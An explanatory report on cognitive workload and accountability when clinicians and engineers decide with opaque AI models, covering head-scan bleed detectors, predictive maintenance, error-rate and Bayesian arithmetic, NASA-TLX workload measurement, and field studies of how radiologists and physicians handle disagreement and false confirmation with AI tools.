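# Cognitive workload and accountability when people decide with opaque AI models

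## What is a worker asked to do when a model gives an answer without reasons?

Hospitals, factories and other workplaces increasingly use machine-learning models, programs that learn patterns from past examples and apply them to new cases, to help people decide. The worker receives the model's *output*, which may be a flag on a scan, a risk score, a suggested diagnosis or a forecast that a machine will break down. Many of these models are *opaque*, which here means that the user cannot find out why the model gave a particular output. The user still makes the decision and answers for it if it goes wrong. Psychologists, engineers, physicians and legal scholars study how working this way affects people's judgement, how much mental effort it takes, and who should be blamed for bad decisions.

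*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022), a field study of radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital, argues that opacity becomes a problem when an expert has to combine a machine's claim with her own knowledge into one decision that she can justify. A radiologist who must rule out a brain bleed has to do this, and so does a maintenance engineer who reads on a screen that a pump bearing will soon fail. The paper points out that opacity itself is common, since people use cars and computers all the time without understanding them.

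### The head scan

A patient arrives at an emergency department with sudden weakness down one side. If a clot is blocking an artery in the brain, a clot-dissolving drug can help. But a bleed can cause the same symptoms, and the drug would make it worse. The *2026 Guideline for the Early Management of Patients With Acute Ischemic Stroke* (Prabhakaran, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends a CT or MRI scan to exclude bleeding before giving the drug. Because the benefit of treatment shrinks with delay, it suggests that hospitals aim to scan within about 25 minutes.

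The scanner sends its images to the hospital's archive, and a copy goes to the model, which returns very little information. NeuroICH, a bleed detector cleared by FDA (2024), the US regulator of medical devices, sends a notification to a specialist's phone when it detects a suspected bleed. The notification includes a preview image that is too poor for diagnosis. It does not mark the suspicious region or show any of the intermediate results behind the alert. Other products reorder the radiologist's queue. Annalise Enterprise, which FDA (2026) cleared for detecting infarcts (brain tissue that has died from lack of blood), can move a scan up the queue but never down.

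A flag means that the model found something suggestive of blood somewhere in the head. The absence of a flag is harder to interpret. Innolitics, which publishes summaries of FDA filings, describes another bleed detector that outputs only a yes-or-no notification and whose permitted uses exclude ruling out a hemorrhage. This patient needs a hemorrhage ruled out, so the radiologist cannot rely on the model for that. She opens the full-quality scan, checks it slice by slice for fresh blood and for harmless things that resemble it, and writes and signs a report. The stroke physician reads the report, examines the patient and decides whether to give the drug.

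Each person in the chain has different information. The developer knows the model but has never met the patient. The radiologist has the flag and every image but cannot see how the model got from one to the other. The stroke physician has the patient, the report, and perhaps the notification. FDA cleared NeuroICH on the condition that clinicians view the proper images and do not rely on the software to make or confirm a diagnosis. The radiologist is therefore supposed to read the scan as she would without the tool, although she may already have seen the flag.

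### The pump bearing

Predictive maintenance means servicing a machine when its measured condition calls for it, rather than after a breakdown or on a fixed schedule. For example, a plant might monitor a cooling pump with vibration and temperature sensors. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (Pashami, Nowaczyk and colleagues, 2023) describes how software turns such readings into a forecast. The software first looks for an anomaly, a significant departure from how this pump, or a fleet of similar pumps, normally behaves. It then determines whether the anomaly is a fault, meaning a deviation beyond what the equipment's specification permits, since an odd reading may only reflect unusual usage. Next, it locates the fault and estimates its severity. Finally, it predicts either the part's remaining useful life or whether the part will fail within a set period. A failure here means a fault that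 has permanently stopped the machine from doing its job.

The engineer may see none of these steps. Her screen might show only "drive-end bearing, failure expected within two weeks." She has to work out whether the readings come from a worn bearing, a heavier load or a loose sensor. To check, she can look at the vibration history, take a handheld meter to the pump, or sample the lubricant. Then she chooses between replacing the bearing tonight, running the pump gently until the next planned stop, and leaving it alone. She signs the work order. The mechanic who carries it out sees the order and eventually the bearing, which nobody else in the chain has looked at. The plant manager mostly sees the cost of the stoppage.

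If the model did give reasons, these people would need different kinds. The survey *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (2024), which shares its title with the work by Pashami and colleagues, finds that many explanations in this field are intended only for the model's designer, though data scientists, managers and mechanics may each need a different kind.

The engineer has more trouble checking the model's answer than the radiologist does. The radiologist can look at the same images that the model analysed, and she has trained for years to read them. The engineer often has to collect fresh evidence and may never learn whether the model was right. As Pashami and colleagues observe, testing an estimate of remaining life means waiting until the equipment wears out, and an engineer who replaces the bearing in time ends that test. If the wrong part is identified as faulty, the mechanic replaces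 a healthy component and the faulty one goes on to fail. Pashami and colleagues claim that a system's effectiveness depends much less on the accuracy of its alerts than on how operators respond. This is a judgement from a position paper, not a measurement, but the steps above help explain why they hold it.

### Why the reasons are missing

Some opacity exists because vendors keep their code, training data or the model's intermediate results secret for commercial reasons. In principle, disclosure can fully remedy this kind of opacity. For example, if a bleed detector computes a map of suspicious regions while producing its answer, the vendor could display the map.

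Some of a model's opacity comes from the user's lack of technical training. A radiologist who received a full specification of the model would probably not be able to read it, so publishing more documents would not help her. Teaching her, or giving her a colleague who can translate, would help if the model is simple enough to explain. An engineer, for example, can learn to follow a model made up of a dozen rules about temperature and vibration.

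Some opacity comes from the scale and form of the model itself, and disclosure cannot remove it. A deep-learning model, the type behind the head-scan tools above, passes its input through many layers of weighted calculations, and no single step corresponds to a reason that a person would give. Lebovitz and colleagues note that even developers may be unable to explain a surprising result. They also doubt that full access would solve the problem, since people have limited time and limited powers of reasoning. Someone with a stroke patient waiting has especially little time. Developers can add an *explanation*, information shown with the output that is meant to tell the user why the model gave it. Experiments are needed to test whether explanations succeed at this.

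Lebovitz and colleagues also distinguish between not knowing why a tool produced a particular result and being unable to evaluate the tool as a whole from its method, training data and test scores. Disclosure helps a great deal with the second problem. Anyone can read the test results for NeuroICH that FDA published, and a hospital can use them to decide whether to buy the tool. A radiologist can learn from them how often the model errs, but not whether it has erred on the scan in front of her.

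### What a flag is worth

Error rates are still the best general information users have about an opaque model, but they are easy to misread. In a hypothetical example, a model checks 1,000 head scans, 20 of which show a bleed. Its *sensitivity*, the share of real bleeds it flags, is 90%. Its *specificity*, the share of bleed-free scans it leaves unflagged, is 95%.

| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
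| Model flags the scan | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Model stays silent | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The model catches 18 of the 20 bleeds (90%) and wrongly flags 49 of the other 980 scans (5%). These percentages describe its performance on scans already known to have a bleed or not. The radiologist starts from whether the model flagged a scan and wants to know if it is right, so she needs two other rates. The *false discovery rate* is the share of flags that are wrong, here 49 out of 67, or 73%. The *false omission rate* is the share of unflagged scans in which the model missed a bleed, here 2 out of 933, or 0.2%.

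So nearly three in four flags are false alarms, while almost all unflagged scans are free of bleeds. Because bleeds are rare, a small error rate on 980 healthy scans produces more flags than a high detection rate on 20 scans with bleeds. Overall accuracy doesn't show this problem. The model is right on 949 of the 1,000 scans, but a program that never flagged anything would be right on 980.

The published figures for NeuroICH show how much depends on the mix of patients. FDA lists a sensitivity of 94.8% and a specificity of 92.5%, from a test on 376 scans of which about 36% contained a bleed. Those percentages work out to 128 correct flags and 18 false ones, so only about 12% of the flags were wrong. Apply the same sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 scans with 20 bleeds and the result is roughly 19 correct flags and 73 false ones, or 79% wrong. The software is identical in both calculations.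 (The 2% in the table is a round number for a hospital's general run of head scans. Among patients with stroke symptoms bleeds are probably commoner, and fewer flags would then be false.)

The same arithmetic works for pumps, with weeks of operation in place of scans, but the counts are harder to determine. Pashami and colleagues warn that in anomaly detection even defining a false alarm takes judgement, and the definition varies between industries.

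### What the checking costs

*Verification* means using evidence other than the model's output to check whether that output is right for this case. Reading the CT slices or testing the pump with a meter counts as verification, but looking again at the flag or the model's stated confidence does not. In the invented hospital, a radiologist who verifies every flag will find no bleed in 49 of the 67 flagged scans. If she also verifies every scan the model didn't flag, she will read 933 more scans to find two bleeds.

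All this adds to her *workload*, the mental effort, time pressure and strain that a task puts on the person doing it. The *verification burden* is the part of the workload that comes from checking a model's outputs. Researchers have to measure whether a tool saves more effort than this burden adds, and they usually use a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). According to Chilvers, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the effects of training in lung transplantation*, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center developed it through more than 40 laboratory simulations, and it has become the most common way to assess mental workload.

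Right after a task, the person rates it on six scales, usually from 0 to 100:

- mental demand, the thinking, searching and deciding involved
- physical demand
- temporal demand, or time pressure
- performance, how well she believes she did (a high mark means badly)
- effort, how hard she had to work to do that well
- frustration

The raw score is the unweighted mean of the six ratings. Say a radiologist rates a difficult scan at 70 for mental demand, 10 for physical demand, 80 for temporal demand, 30 for performance, 60 for effort and 50 for frustration. The ratings add up to 300, so the raw score is 50. The original version adds weights. The person goes through all 15 pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that mattered more for the task, and each scale's weight is the number of times she picked it. If the radiologist picks temporal and mental demand most often, her weighted score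 will be above 50, even though the ratings are the same. A raw score from one experiment and a weighted score from another are not directly comparable.

The separate scales are often more informative than the total. Chilvers and colleagues had one senior surgeon fill in the questionnaire after 60 lung transplants. The surgeon's mean score for mental demand was more than twice as high when supervising a trainee's half of the operation as when operating alone, but the surgeon's rating of the performance hardly differed. Although this is one surgeon's self-report, and about supervising a trainee rather than a model, it shows that oversight can be harder work than doing the job oneself, and that someone who looked only at results would not notice. Because the questionnaire rates the task as a whole, researchers who want to isolate the burden of verifying an opaque model's answers have to compare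 similar tasks with and without the checking.

### Signing for the decision

After checking an output, the worker signs off on the decision and needs a *justification*, the reasons they can give others for having followed or overridden the output. A worker can justify a decision without verifying the output. An engineer who replaces a bearing because the model's last nine alarms were all correct has a reason that her manager may well accept, but she has not verified anything about this bearing. A radiologist who sees fresh blood on the scan has verified the output and also has a reason to give others.

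*Accountability* is the obligation to explain a decision to others and face consequences for it. *Liability* is the narrower legal duty to compensate for harm, and it may fall on a hospital or manufacturer as well as on the person who signed. Product documents tend to state the clinician's role explicitly. The FDA papers on Annalise Enterprise describe an older tool, Rapid NCCT Stroke, which flags bleeds, and state that the notified clinicians are "ultimately responsible" for reviewing the full images.

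An *override* is a worker's decision against the model's output. *Overreliance* is following the model when it is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting it when it is right. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or its lack of an alert, even when other available evidence contradicts it. In the table, a radiologist over-relies if she accepts one of the 49 false flags, and a patient with a clot may then go without the drug. She also over-relies if she accepts the model's result for one of the two bleeds it failed to flag, and that patient may then receive the drug. She under-relies if she dismisses one of the 18 correct flags, perhaps because so many others were false, and reports the scan as clear. In that case too, a patient with a bleed may receive the drug.

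## What happens when the model and the worker disagree?

A worker can disagree with a model only if she has a view of her own. Radiologists in the hospital that Lebovitz and colleagues studied always had one, because they judged the images before they looked at the AI result. The researchers could therefore observe what experts do when an unexplained AI result contradicts their judgement.

### Ten months in three departments

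From January 2019, the researchers spent ten months and more than 500 hours observing 40 radiologists at a hospital they call Urbanside. They took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses and held 33 interviews. Because the radiologists were also teaching students, they often reasoned aloud as they worked. Many of the diagnoses involved no AI, which gave the researchers a comparison. *Diagnostic Doubt and Artificial Intelligence* (Lebovitz, 2019), an earlier conference paper from the same fieldwork, reports that about a third of the diagnoses involved an AI tool.

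The chest department searched CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer. The breast department read mammograms. The pediatric department estimated "bone age", the maturity of a child's skeleton, by comparing a hand x-ray with a textbook's standard images, one for each year of age. All three tools used neural networks, had published results close to those of radiologists, and did not explain their output. The lung tool drew a circle on the scan, the breast tool drew a small star, triangle or plus sign, and the bone-age tool gave a figure such as 11 years 8 months.

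In every department, the tool's result differed from the radiologist's in most of the cases the researchers watched. The lung and breast tools sometimes left out an area the radiologist had found suspicious, but far more often they marked areas she had not. Radiologists reacted with doubt, sometimes about their own judgment. One breast radiologist could not see why the tool had marked some specks of calcium and not others that looked identical to her. A pediatric radiologist who kept disagreeing with the bone-age tool wondered whether she was the one who couldn't read bone ages. Lebovitz concludes in the conference paper that the tools made routine diagnoses less routine.

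### Interrogating a result

Only the chest radiologists regularly used the AI's results in their final judgements. They related the results to what they already knew, using methods that Lebovitz and colleagues call *AI interrogation practices*.

The radiologist first finished her own search, scrolling quickly through thick slices of the lung and then slowly through thin ones. She then clicked an icon to jump to the first circle, zoomed in, and scrolled back and forth through the neighbouring slices. A white dot that continues from slice to slice is probably a blood vessel, while one that stops abruptly may be a nodule. She changed the contrast to judge the spot's size, shape and density. If the patient had earlier scans, she checked whether the spot had changed. Then she accepted the mark, overruled it, or combined it with her own finding to make a new diagnosis.

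The tool marked three places that one radiologist had not flagged. After examining each, he rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Another radiologist looked at two unexpected marks and recognised bits of bone that can resemble nodules. Radiologists who checked the marks this way felt more confident in the final diagnosis, even when they had overruled the tool.

The researchers describe the process as building an understanding of the AI result, but the radiologist learned only what was inside the circle, not why the tool had drawn it. Interrogation combines verification with a willingness to change one's mind. It can work with a completely opaque tool, as long as the output points to something the expert can examine.

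It also takes time, though the study doesn't report how much. Radiologists normally ask a colleague for an opinion only when they are unusually unsure, but the tools gave one on every case, including the easy ones. The chest radiologists thought the lung tool was worth the trouble. When its results failed to load one afternoon, a radiologist messaged the technician, phoned, set the scan aside while she waited, and finally, reluctantly wrote her report without them.

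### Why the other two departments did not

Each breast radiologist evaluated more than 100 patients a day and spent under three minutes on the average case. They glanced briefly at most of the tool's marks and dismissed them. A quick dismissal could have a good reason. One radiologist dismissed a mark because she had already seen the same mass on images from a couple of years before. The radiologists also gave little weight to the absence of a mark. One explained that she could not call off a biopsy of a worrying spot just because the tool had not marked it.

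The pediatric radiologists were enthusiastic about their tool but had few ways to examine its results. One judged a boy's bone age to be between 8 and 9, while the tool put it close to 10. She reviewed the same x-ray and textbook again, found nothing new, and kept her answer. The algorithm's makers had a way to map which parts of the x-ray had most influenced a result, but Urbanside had not implemented it.

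Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that three things decide whether experts interrogate a tool: whether it reduces their uncertainty, how much time they have, and how rich their other evidence is. They found no notable difference in attitudes to AI between the departments. The suggestion is plausible, but the departments differed in all three respects, and also in the disease and the tool, so the study can't show which of these differences mattered.

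The study also cannot show that interrogation made diagnoses more accurate, because the researchers had no long-term record of what happened to the patients. In one case, a breast radiologist recalled a woman for more images of a spot that the tool had not marked, and a colleague judged it benign a week later. Heeding the tool might have spared the patient a visit, but nobody could be certain of that without later follow-up.

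### What later field research adds

Radiologists who read head scans seem to respond to a tool that disagrees with them much as the breast radiologists did. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely with an AI tool that detects brain bleeds. Thirty-three said they trusted the tool's output when it agreed with their own reading, and two said they trusted it when it conflicted. Twenty said that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their decisions, and 21 felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the tool.

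If a radiologist trusts a model only when it agrees with her, it cannot correct her mistakes. Still, if false alarms are as common as in the thousand-scan example, where nearly three in four flags were wrong, it is reasonable for her to hesitate to believe a flag that contradicts her.

People may also be easier to sway than they admit. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* describes an experiment in which radiologists read chest x-rays. When they worked alone, they wrongly called disease-free images abnormal 51% of the time. When a false AI result labelled the same images abnormal, the rate rose to 80–86%, depending on how the experimenters presented the result. Only eight images carried these false alarms, so the percentages are rough. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* describes a pilot study in which general practitioners diagnosed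 skin lesions before and after seeing fictitious AI advice. Wrong advice cut their rate of correct diagnoses by 24 percentage points, while their confidence rose by 5.7 points.

Disagreements also cluster in certain patients. *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* (Mahdavi, White and colleagues, 2026) compared cardiologists with software that looks for coronary artery disease, a narrowing of the heart's arteries, in ultrasound images of the heart under stress. The study covered 854 trial patients, and the software rejected the images of 222 as too poor to analyse. When both gave a definite answer, they agreed on 512 patients (82%) and disagreed on 113. But most of the agreement was on patients both considered free of disease. Of the 151 patients in whom at least one suspected disease, both suspected it in only 38.

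The cardiologists and the software disagreed on 28% of patients who already had a diagnosis of coronary disease and on 16% of the others. Disagreement was also more common in people with diabetes or high blood pressure. Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions, since the cardiologists checked for any abnormal movement of the heart wall under stress, while the software checked for a severe narrowing.

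Mahdavi and colleagues also asked 61 UK cardiologists what they would do if an AI tool contradicted them. Most said they would look for more evidence by ordering another test, reviewing the data or asking a colleague. The cardiologists mainly attributed such conflicts to the tools' lack of information about the patient's history and other illnesses.

Whether the AI or the human is usually right depends on the patients and on who reads the images. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested a tool on children with a brittle-bone disease. Five or more radiologists contradicted it on 86 occasions and were right on 76 of them, though five radiologists who agree are more likely to be right than one. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, reports nearly the opposite. The AI was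 right in 55% of its disagreements with senior specialists and 67% of those with junior trainees.

### How far should a flag move her?

Suppose a radiologist has read a head scan as normal and puts the chance of a bleed at 1%. If the model then flags the scan, how much should she raise her estimate?

The answer depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times as likely the model is to flag a scan with a bleed as a scan without one. In the thousand-scan example, the model flagged 90% of bleeds and 5% of bleed-free scans, so the ratio is 0.90/0.05 = 18. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds of a bleed by this ratio. A 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99. A flag raises the odds to 18 to 99, which is a chance of 18/(18 + 99), or about 15%.

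Counting cases gives the same result. Out of 10,000 scans that she reads as normal with this much confidence, 100 contain a bleed and 9,900 don't. The model flags 90 of the scans with a bleed and 495 of those without one, so 90 of the 585 flags are right.

But the 5% is an average over all bleed-free scans, and the rate may differ for scans like the one she is reading. Suppose hers shows calcium deposits in the membrane between the two halves of the brain. Calcium looks white on CT, like fresh blood, and many of the radiologists Del Gaizo and colleagues surveyed blamed it for false alarms. If the model wrongly flags 30% of bleed-free scans that look like this one, the ratio is 0.90/0.30 = 3. The odds become 3 to 99, and the chance of a bleed is about 3%.

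The 90% may not apply either. A bleed that a careful radiologist has overlooked is probably small or faint, and the model may be worse at finding bleeds of that kind. But if the scan contains nothing that resembles blood, the model might almost never flag it by mistake, and then a flag should alarm her. All the figures below are invented and start from her 1%.

| Scans like this one | Bleeds flagged | Bleed-free scans flagged | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a bleed after the flag |
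|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average scan | 90% | 5% | 18 | 15% |
| Calcium that resembles blood | 90% | 30% | 3 | 3% |
| Same, but any bleed is faint | 45% | 30% | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| Nothing that resembles blood | 90% | 1% | 90 | 48% |

Because the model is opaque, she can't tell which row applies to her case. She can see the calcium, but she can't tell whether the model reacted to it or to something she missed. A colleague who disagreed could point to the white line in the middle, and she could judge the objection at once. Published error rates can't replace that explanation, because they average over all the rows. The engineer with the pump has the same difficulty when an alarm arrives just after the load has gone up. If load changes often cause false alarms, an alarm caused by one is weak evidence of a fault, but her screen doesn't show the cause.

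Whichever of these numbers is right, it is sensible for her to look at the scan again, because a second look takes little time and missing a bleed could do much more harm. The ratio still matters afterwards. Suppose a second look would find 80% of the bleeds she missed the first time, and she finds nothing. If the average ratio of 18 was right, the chance of a bleed falls from 15% to about 3.5%, and she should be more worried than before the flag. If the right ratio was 3, the chance is now 0.6%, and she should be less worried than before the flag. She might reasonably call a colleague in the first case and sign the report in the second, but she doesn't know which case she is in.

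The model can also disagree with her by not flagging a bleed she sees. If she is 95% sure of the bleed, the likelihood ratio is 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105. Her odds drop from 19 to 1 to about 2 to 1, which leaves a 67% chance of a bleed, far too high to give a clot-dissolving drug. The breast radiologist who refused to cancel a biopsy even though the software had not marked the spot had a sound rule, at least for a tool with error rates like these.

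### When both are wrong

A disagreement gives the worker a reason to look again, which she lacks when the model repeats her mistake. Rosenbacke (2025), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, calls such mistaken agreement *false confirmation* and distinguishes it from *false conflict*, in which a wrong model leads a clinician to abandon a correct diagnosis.

Rosenbacke asked eleven physicians to diagnose recurrent ear infections in children, first alone, then with an AI's answer, and then with an explanation added. They made 330 diagnoses and thought aloud as they worked. When the AI confirmed a wrong diagnosis, almost nobody changed it, and the interviews suggest that the physicians did not consider that the AI might be wrong too. These false confirmations made up two-thirds of all errors, partly because Rosenbacke deliberately used an AI that was wrong 40% of the time, which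 gave it many chances to confirm a physician's mistake.

He and two colleagues then reanalysed another team's larger experiment, in which 109 clinicians judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors* (Wies, Hauser and Brinker, 2024), by members of the original team, gives full counts for the 1,508 diagnoses in which the AI supplied explanations.

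| First diagnosis and AI result | Cases | Final diagnosis right | Final diagnosis wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 853 | 795 | 58 |
| Clinician wrong, AI right | 359 | 199 | 160 |
| Clinician right, AI wrong | 146 | 82 | 64 |
| Both wrong | 150 | 19 | 131 |

Overall, the AI seems to have helped, since correct diagnoses rose from 999 to 1,095. When the AI contradicted them, clinicians corrected 199 errors and made 64 new ones. Of the 150 errors that clinicians and the AI shared, 131 remained. These made up about a third of the final errors, half the share in the ear study, and this AI was wrong in only 20% of cases. The clinicians judged the same lesions again after at least two weeks, so some may have changed their minds for reasons unrelated to the AI.

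The two teams agree that the best clinicians did worse with the AI's help. The top 15 made 26 errors alone and 38 with the AI, out of 205 diagnoses. This is weaker evidence than it looks because each clinician made only about 14 diagnoses, so some of the 15 probably ranked at the top through luck and would have scored lower the second time anyway. The teams disagree about the weakest clinicians. Rosenbacke credits the AI with helping to eliminate the errors they made by overriding correct advice, but Wies and colleagues point out that they were still wrong in 52 of the 104 cases in which the AI could have corrected them.

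The counts reported by Wies and colleagues suggest that the clinicians' errors and the AI's were related, although the researchers call the correctness of the two independent because the clinicians gave their first diagnosis without seeing the AI's. The clinicians were wrong in 34% of cases and the AI in 20%, so if the errors were independent, both would have been wrong about 100 times. Both were wrong 150 times, presumably because some lesions are hard for everyone. Even so, when the clinician and the AI agreed, they were right 85% of the time, compared with 66% for the clinicians alone.

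In *AI and XAI Second Opinion*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) discuss a dispute between two pairs of ethicists about whether an AI can replace a second doctor. Kempt and Nagel would call in another human only when the AI's conclusion differs substantially from the first doctor's. Jongsma and Sand want a second human opinion either way. In the melanoma data, Kempt and Nagel's rule would send 505 cases to another doctor, but none of the 150 in which the first doctor and the AI made the same error. Jongsma and Sand's rule would add the 1,003 cases in which the two agreed, about one in seven of which contains an error.

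Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend that physicians decide before consulting the AI and critically examine any explanation it gives, and that hospitals use prompts to remind physicians that they and the AI can agree and both be wrong. The radiologists at Urbanside already decided before consulting the AI. This keeps the AI from influencing their first judgement, but they and the AI can still both get a hard case wrong.

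The result is different for head scans. If the radiologist puts the chance of a bleed at 1% and the model doesn't flag one, average error rates imply that the chance falls to about 0.1%, or one missed bleed in 940 scans on which they agree. If the model finds only half of the bleeds that the radiologist overlooks, the rate is one in 190. A hospital that used a second reader for these scans, as well as for disagreements, would pay to have many normal scans reread for each bleed found, though each of those bleeds could be fatal.

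## Does AI assistance reduce mental workload or turn it into checking?

Catching errors through second looks or second readers takes extra work, but hospitals often adopt AI tools because their staff are already overworked.

Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, reviewed the evidence on whether AI tools reduce workload in health care. They searched for studies from January 2015 to January 2026 that measured workload or burnout with an established questionnaire such as the NASA-TLX. They found 21 studies, with 2,885 participants in seven countries.

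Most of this evidence concerns tools that write clinical notes. Thirteen of the 21 studies tested such tools, with 2,475 participants. The three studies of decision-support tools had 116 participants in total. The review gives a participant count for only one of the three studies of imaging tools, which had 12. The other two studies tested a program that drafts replies to patients' messages and a phone app meant to relieve burnout among nurses. An average across all 21 studies would therefore mostly reflect the results for note-writing tools.

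None of the studies measured the burden of checking with a validated questionnaire, meaning one tested to confirm that it measures what it should. Gong and colleagues conclude that they can't tell whether AI reduces clinicians' mental burden or moves it from writing to verifying. The studies do compare total workload with and without a tool, and a few give enough detail for a reasonable guess about the burden of checking.

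### Tools that write the notes

An *ambient* documentation tool listens to the conversation between clinician and patient and drafts the note, which the clinician edits and signs. The best evidence on these tools comes from two randomised trials in the review. Lukac and colleagues (2025) assigned 238 US physicians to one of two tools or to their usual way of working. After 12 weeks, physicians with either tool reported a significantly lower task load, but only one tool significantly reduced time spent on notes. Afshar and colleagues (2025) introduced a tool to 66 practitioners at staggered dates over 24 weeks and found less exhaustion and less detachment from other people.

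Gong and colleagues also pooled studies that used comparable measures. In three before-and-after studies with 502 clinicians, the odds of burnout roughly halved after the tool arrived (odds ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.86). That interval describes the uncertainty about the average effect. The *prediction interval*, the range in which the effect at a new hospital would probably fall, ran from 0.06 to 3.82. Values above 1 mean more burnout, so these three studies can't rule out that burnout would increase at a new hospital.

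Only two studies could go into the pooled NASA-TLX results. Ratings of effort and of mental demand each fell by a very large 1.29 standard deviations, but the confidence interval for mental demand runs from −3.64 to 1.07, which includes no change. Much of that width comes from a deliberately cautious method, which with two studies makes the interval about 6.5 times as wide as the conventional one. Gong and colleagues call the overall evidence that note-writing tools reduce workload moderately certain, but in their table of pooled results they give that grade only to the evidence on effort. They grade the certainty of the evidence as low for time pressure and very low for mental demand.

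Some individual results sound larger than they are. In *Impact of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Cognitive Load* (Hudson, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025), 40 clinicians used a note-writing tool in one clinic session and their usual method in another, in random order. The sum of three NASA-TLX ratings was 221 with the usual method and 118 with the tool. The paper reports a 60.7% difference, which matches the drop divided by the average of the two scores. Measured against the usual method, the reduction is 47%. That is still large, but it comes from a single session with each method, and one co-author is the vendor's chief clinical officer.

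A more recent study comes closer to measuring the checking itself. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) followed the introduction of a note-writing tool in 14 emergency departments of one US health system. It measured how long clinicians spent editing each note between the first draft and the signature, excluding the time spent composing the draft. Among 164 clinicians who wrote notes both with and without the tool, the median editing time was 19.2 minutes with it and 18.4 minutes without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

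Clinicians typed 722 fewer characters per note with the tool, but revising the tool's draft took them about as long as revising their own. The researchers did not test the notes for invented or missing facts, so it is unclear whether that editing time was enough to find any errors.

### Tools that flag and warn

The results for imaging and decision support are mixed, and Gong and colleagues rate the certainty of both as very low. Their main imaging example is a program that detects suspicious areas on prostate MRI scans. Wenderott, Krups and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective effects of an artificial intelligence-based computer-aided detection system for prostate imaging*, observed a hospital department in Bonn for three months before and three months after it adopted the program. The radiologists' NASA-TLX scores did not change significantly.

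The work didn't get faster either. According to *The Impact of AI-Based Detection Aid on Radiologists' Workload May Be Limited*, a summary of the study, the average case took 17.0 minutes before and 18.8 minutes after, a difference that could easily be chance. Gong and colleagues also report a significant rise in reading time from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes, apparently only for complex cases. The study was small, with 50 readings before and 41 after. The researchers expected about nine participants, according to its registry entry, University Hospital Bonn's *Effects of an AI-based software on clinical workflow and clinician outcomes*. With so few people, the study could have missed a moderate change in workload in either direction.

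Other prostate programs have done better. In *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software*, 16 radiologists read stored scans with and without a detection program, and the program cut the median reading time from 423 seconds to 185. Radiologists in this kind of experiment don't get calls from wards, and no patient depends on their reports. Cancer was also present in 37.5% of the test cases, a high rate that lowers the share of flags that are false.

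But *Automated MRI system for clinically significant prostate cancer detection* reports a success in routine practice, where the introduction of a different program coincided with a 32% reduction in radiology workload over 1,978 consecutive examinations. Radiology papers often use "workload" to mean the amount of work rather than the strain it causes, so this percentage may not be comparable with a NASA-TLX score. Still, the Bonn result doesn't hold for every prostate program.

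The clearest increase in mental workload was in a pediatric emergency department. Hospitals use models to warn staff early of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Kandaswamy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 40 clinicians and nurses about such a model, and Gong and colleagues report that the average NASA-TLX workload score rose from 43 to 57.

*Assessment of Healthcare Provider Workload in Neonatal Resuscitation* cites a meta-analysis in which the median workload score for medical tasks was 50.6, with a range of 39 to 61. The sepsis model raised the staff's workload from near the bottom of that range to near the top, which is more than the 10 points that Gong and colleagues treat as the smallest difference that matters.

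*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) describes an alert that interrupts the nurse when the model's score for a child crosses a threshold. The clinicians then call a "sepsis huddle" to discuss the patient, so one alert can take up several people's time, whether or not the child has sepsis.

Two other decision aids may have reduced workload. Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested a program that guides massive transfusion, the rapid replacement of large amounts of blood. In simulated cases, 44 physicians and nurses rated their workload at 57.1 with the program and 64.5 with a paper protocol. The difference is statistically significant but smaller than the 10-point mark.

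Richardson and colleagues (2019) tested PedsGuide, a mobile app that helps pediatricians follow guidelines, with 32 physicians, also in simulation. Gong and colleagues' table shows that mental demand nearly halved, from 11.8 to 6.34, but they write in their discussion that the app improved adherence to guidelines without lowering mental workload. These statements conflict, so the PedsGuide result is weak evidence for or against a reduction in workload.

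A study published after the review's search ended also found lower workload. For *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness*, Mircea, McFadyen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 131 clinicians in nine English mental-health services. Some of their patients had first talked to a chatbot, which asked about symptoms, chose further questionnaires, and sent the clinician a report with the patient's risk level and likely problems. Others had come by phone or through a family doctor, usually with much less information.

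On a scale from 0 to 6, the clinicians rated their cognitive load at 3.5 for assessments with a chatbot report and 3.9 for those without one. With the report, they felt better prepared and less rushed, but their ratings of how hard they had to work did not differ significantly. These results call for caution because the clinicians answered a single survey from memory, the two groups of patients may have differed, and at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the chatbot. A human assistant who had collected the same questionnaires might have helped just as much.

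### Why some tools relieve and others burden

Gong and colleagues suggest that the effect on workload depends on the kind of output. A note-writing tool produces a draft, which the clinician reviews and approves. An alert or a mark on a scan is a claim that the clinician has to check against the patient or the image at the moment of decision. This hypothesis fits most of their studies, but it doesn't explain why some detection programs save time.

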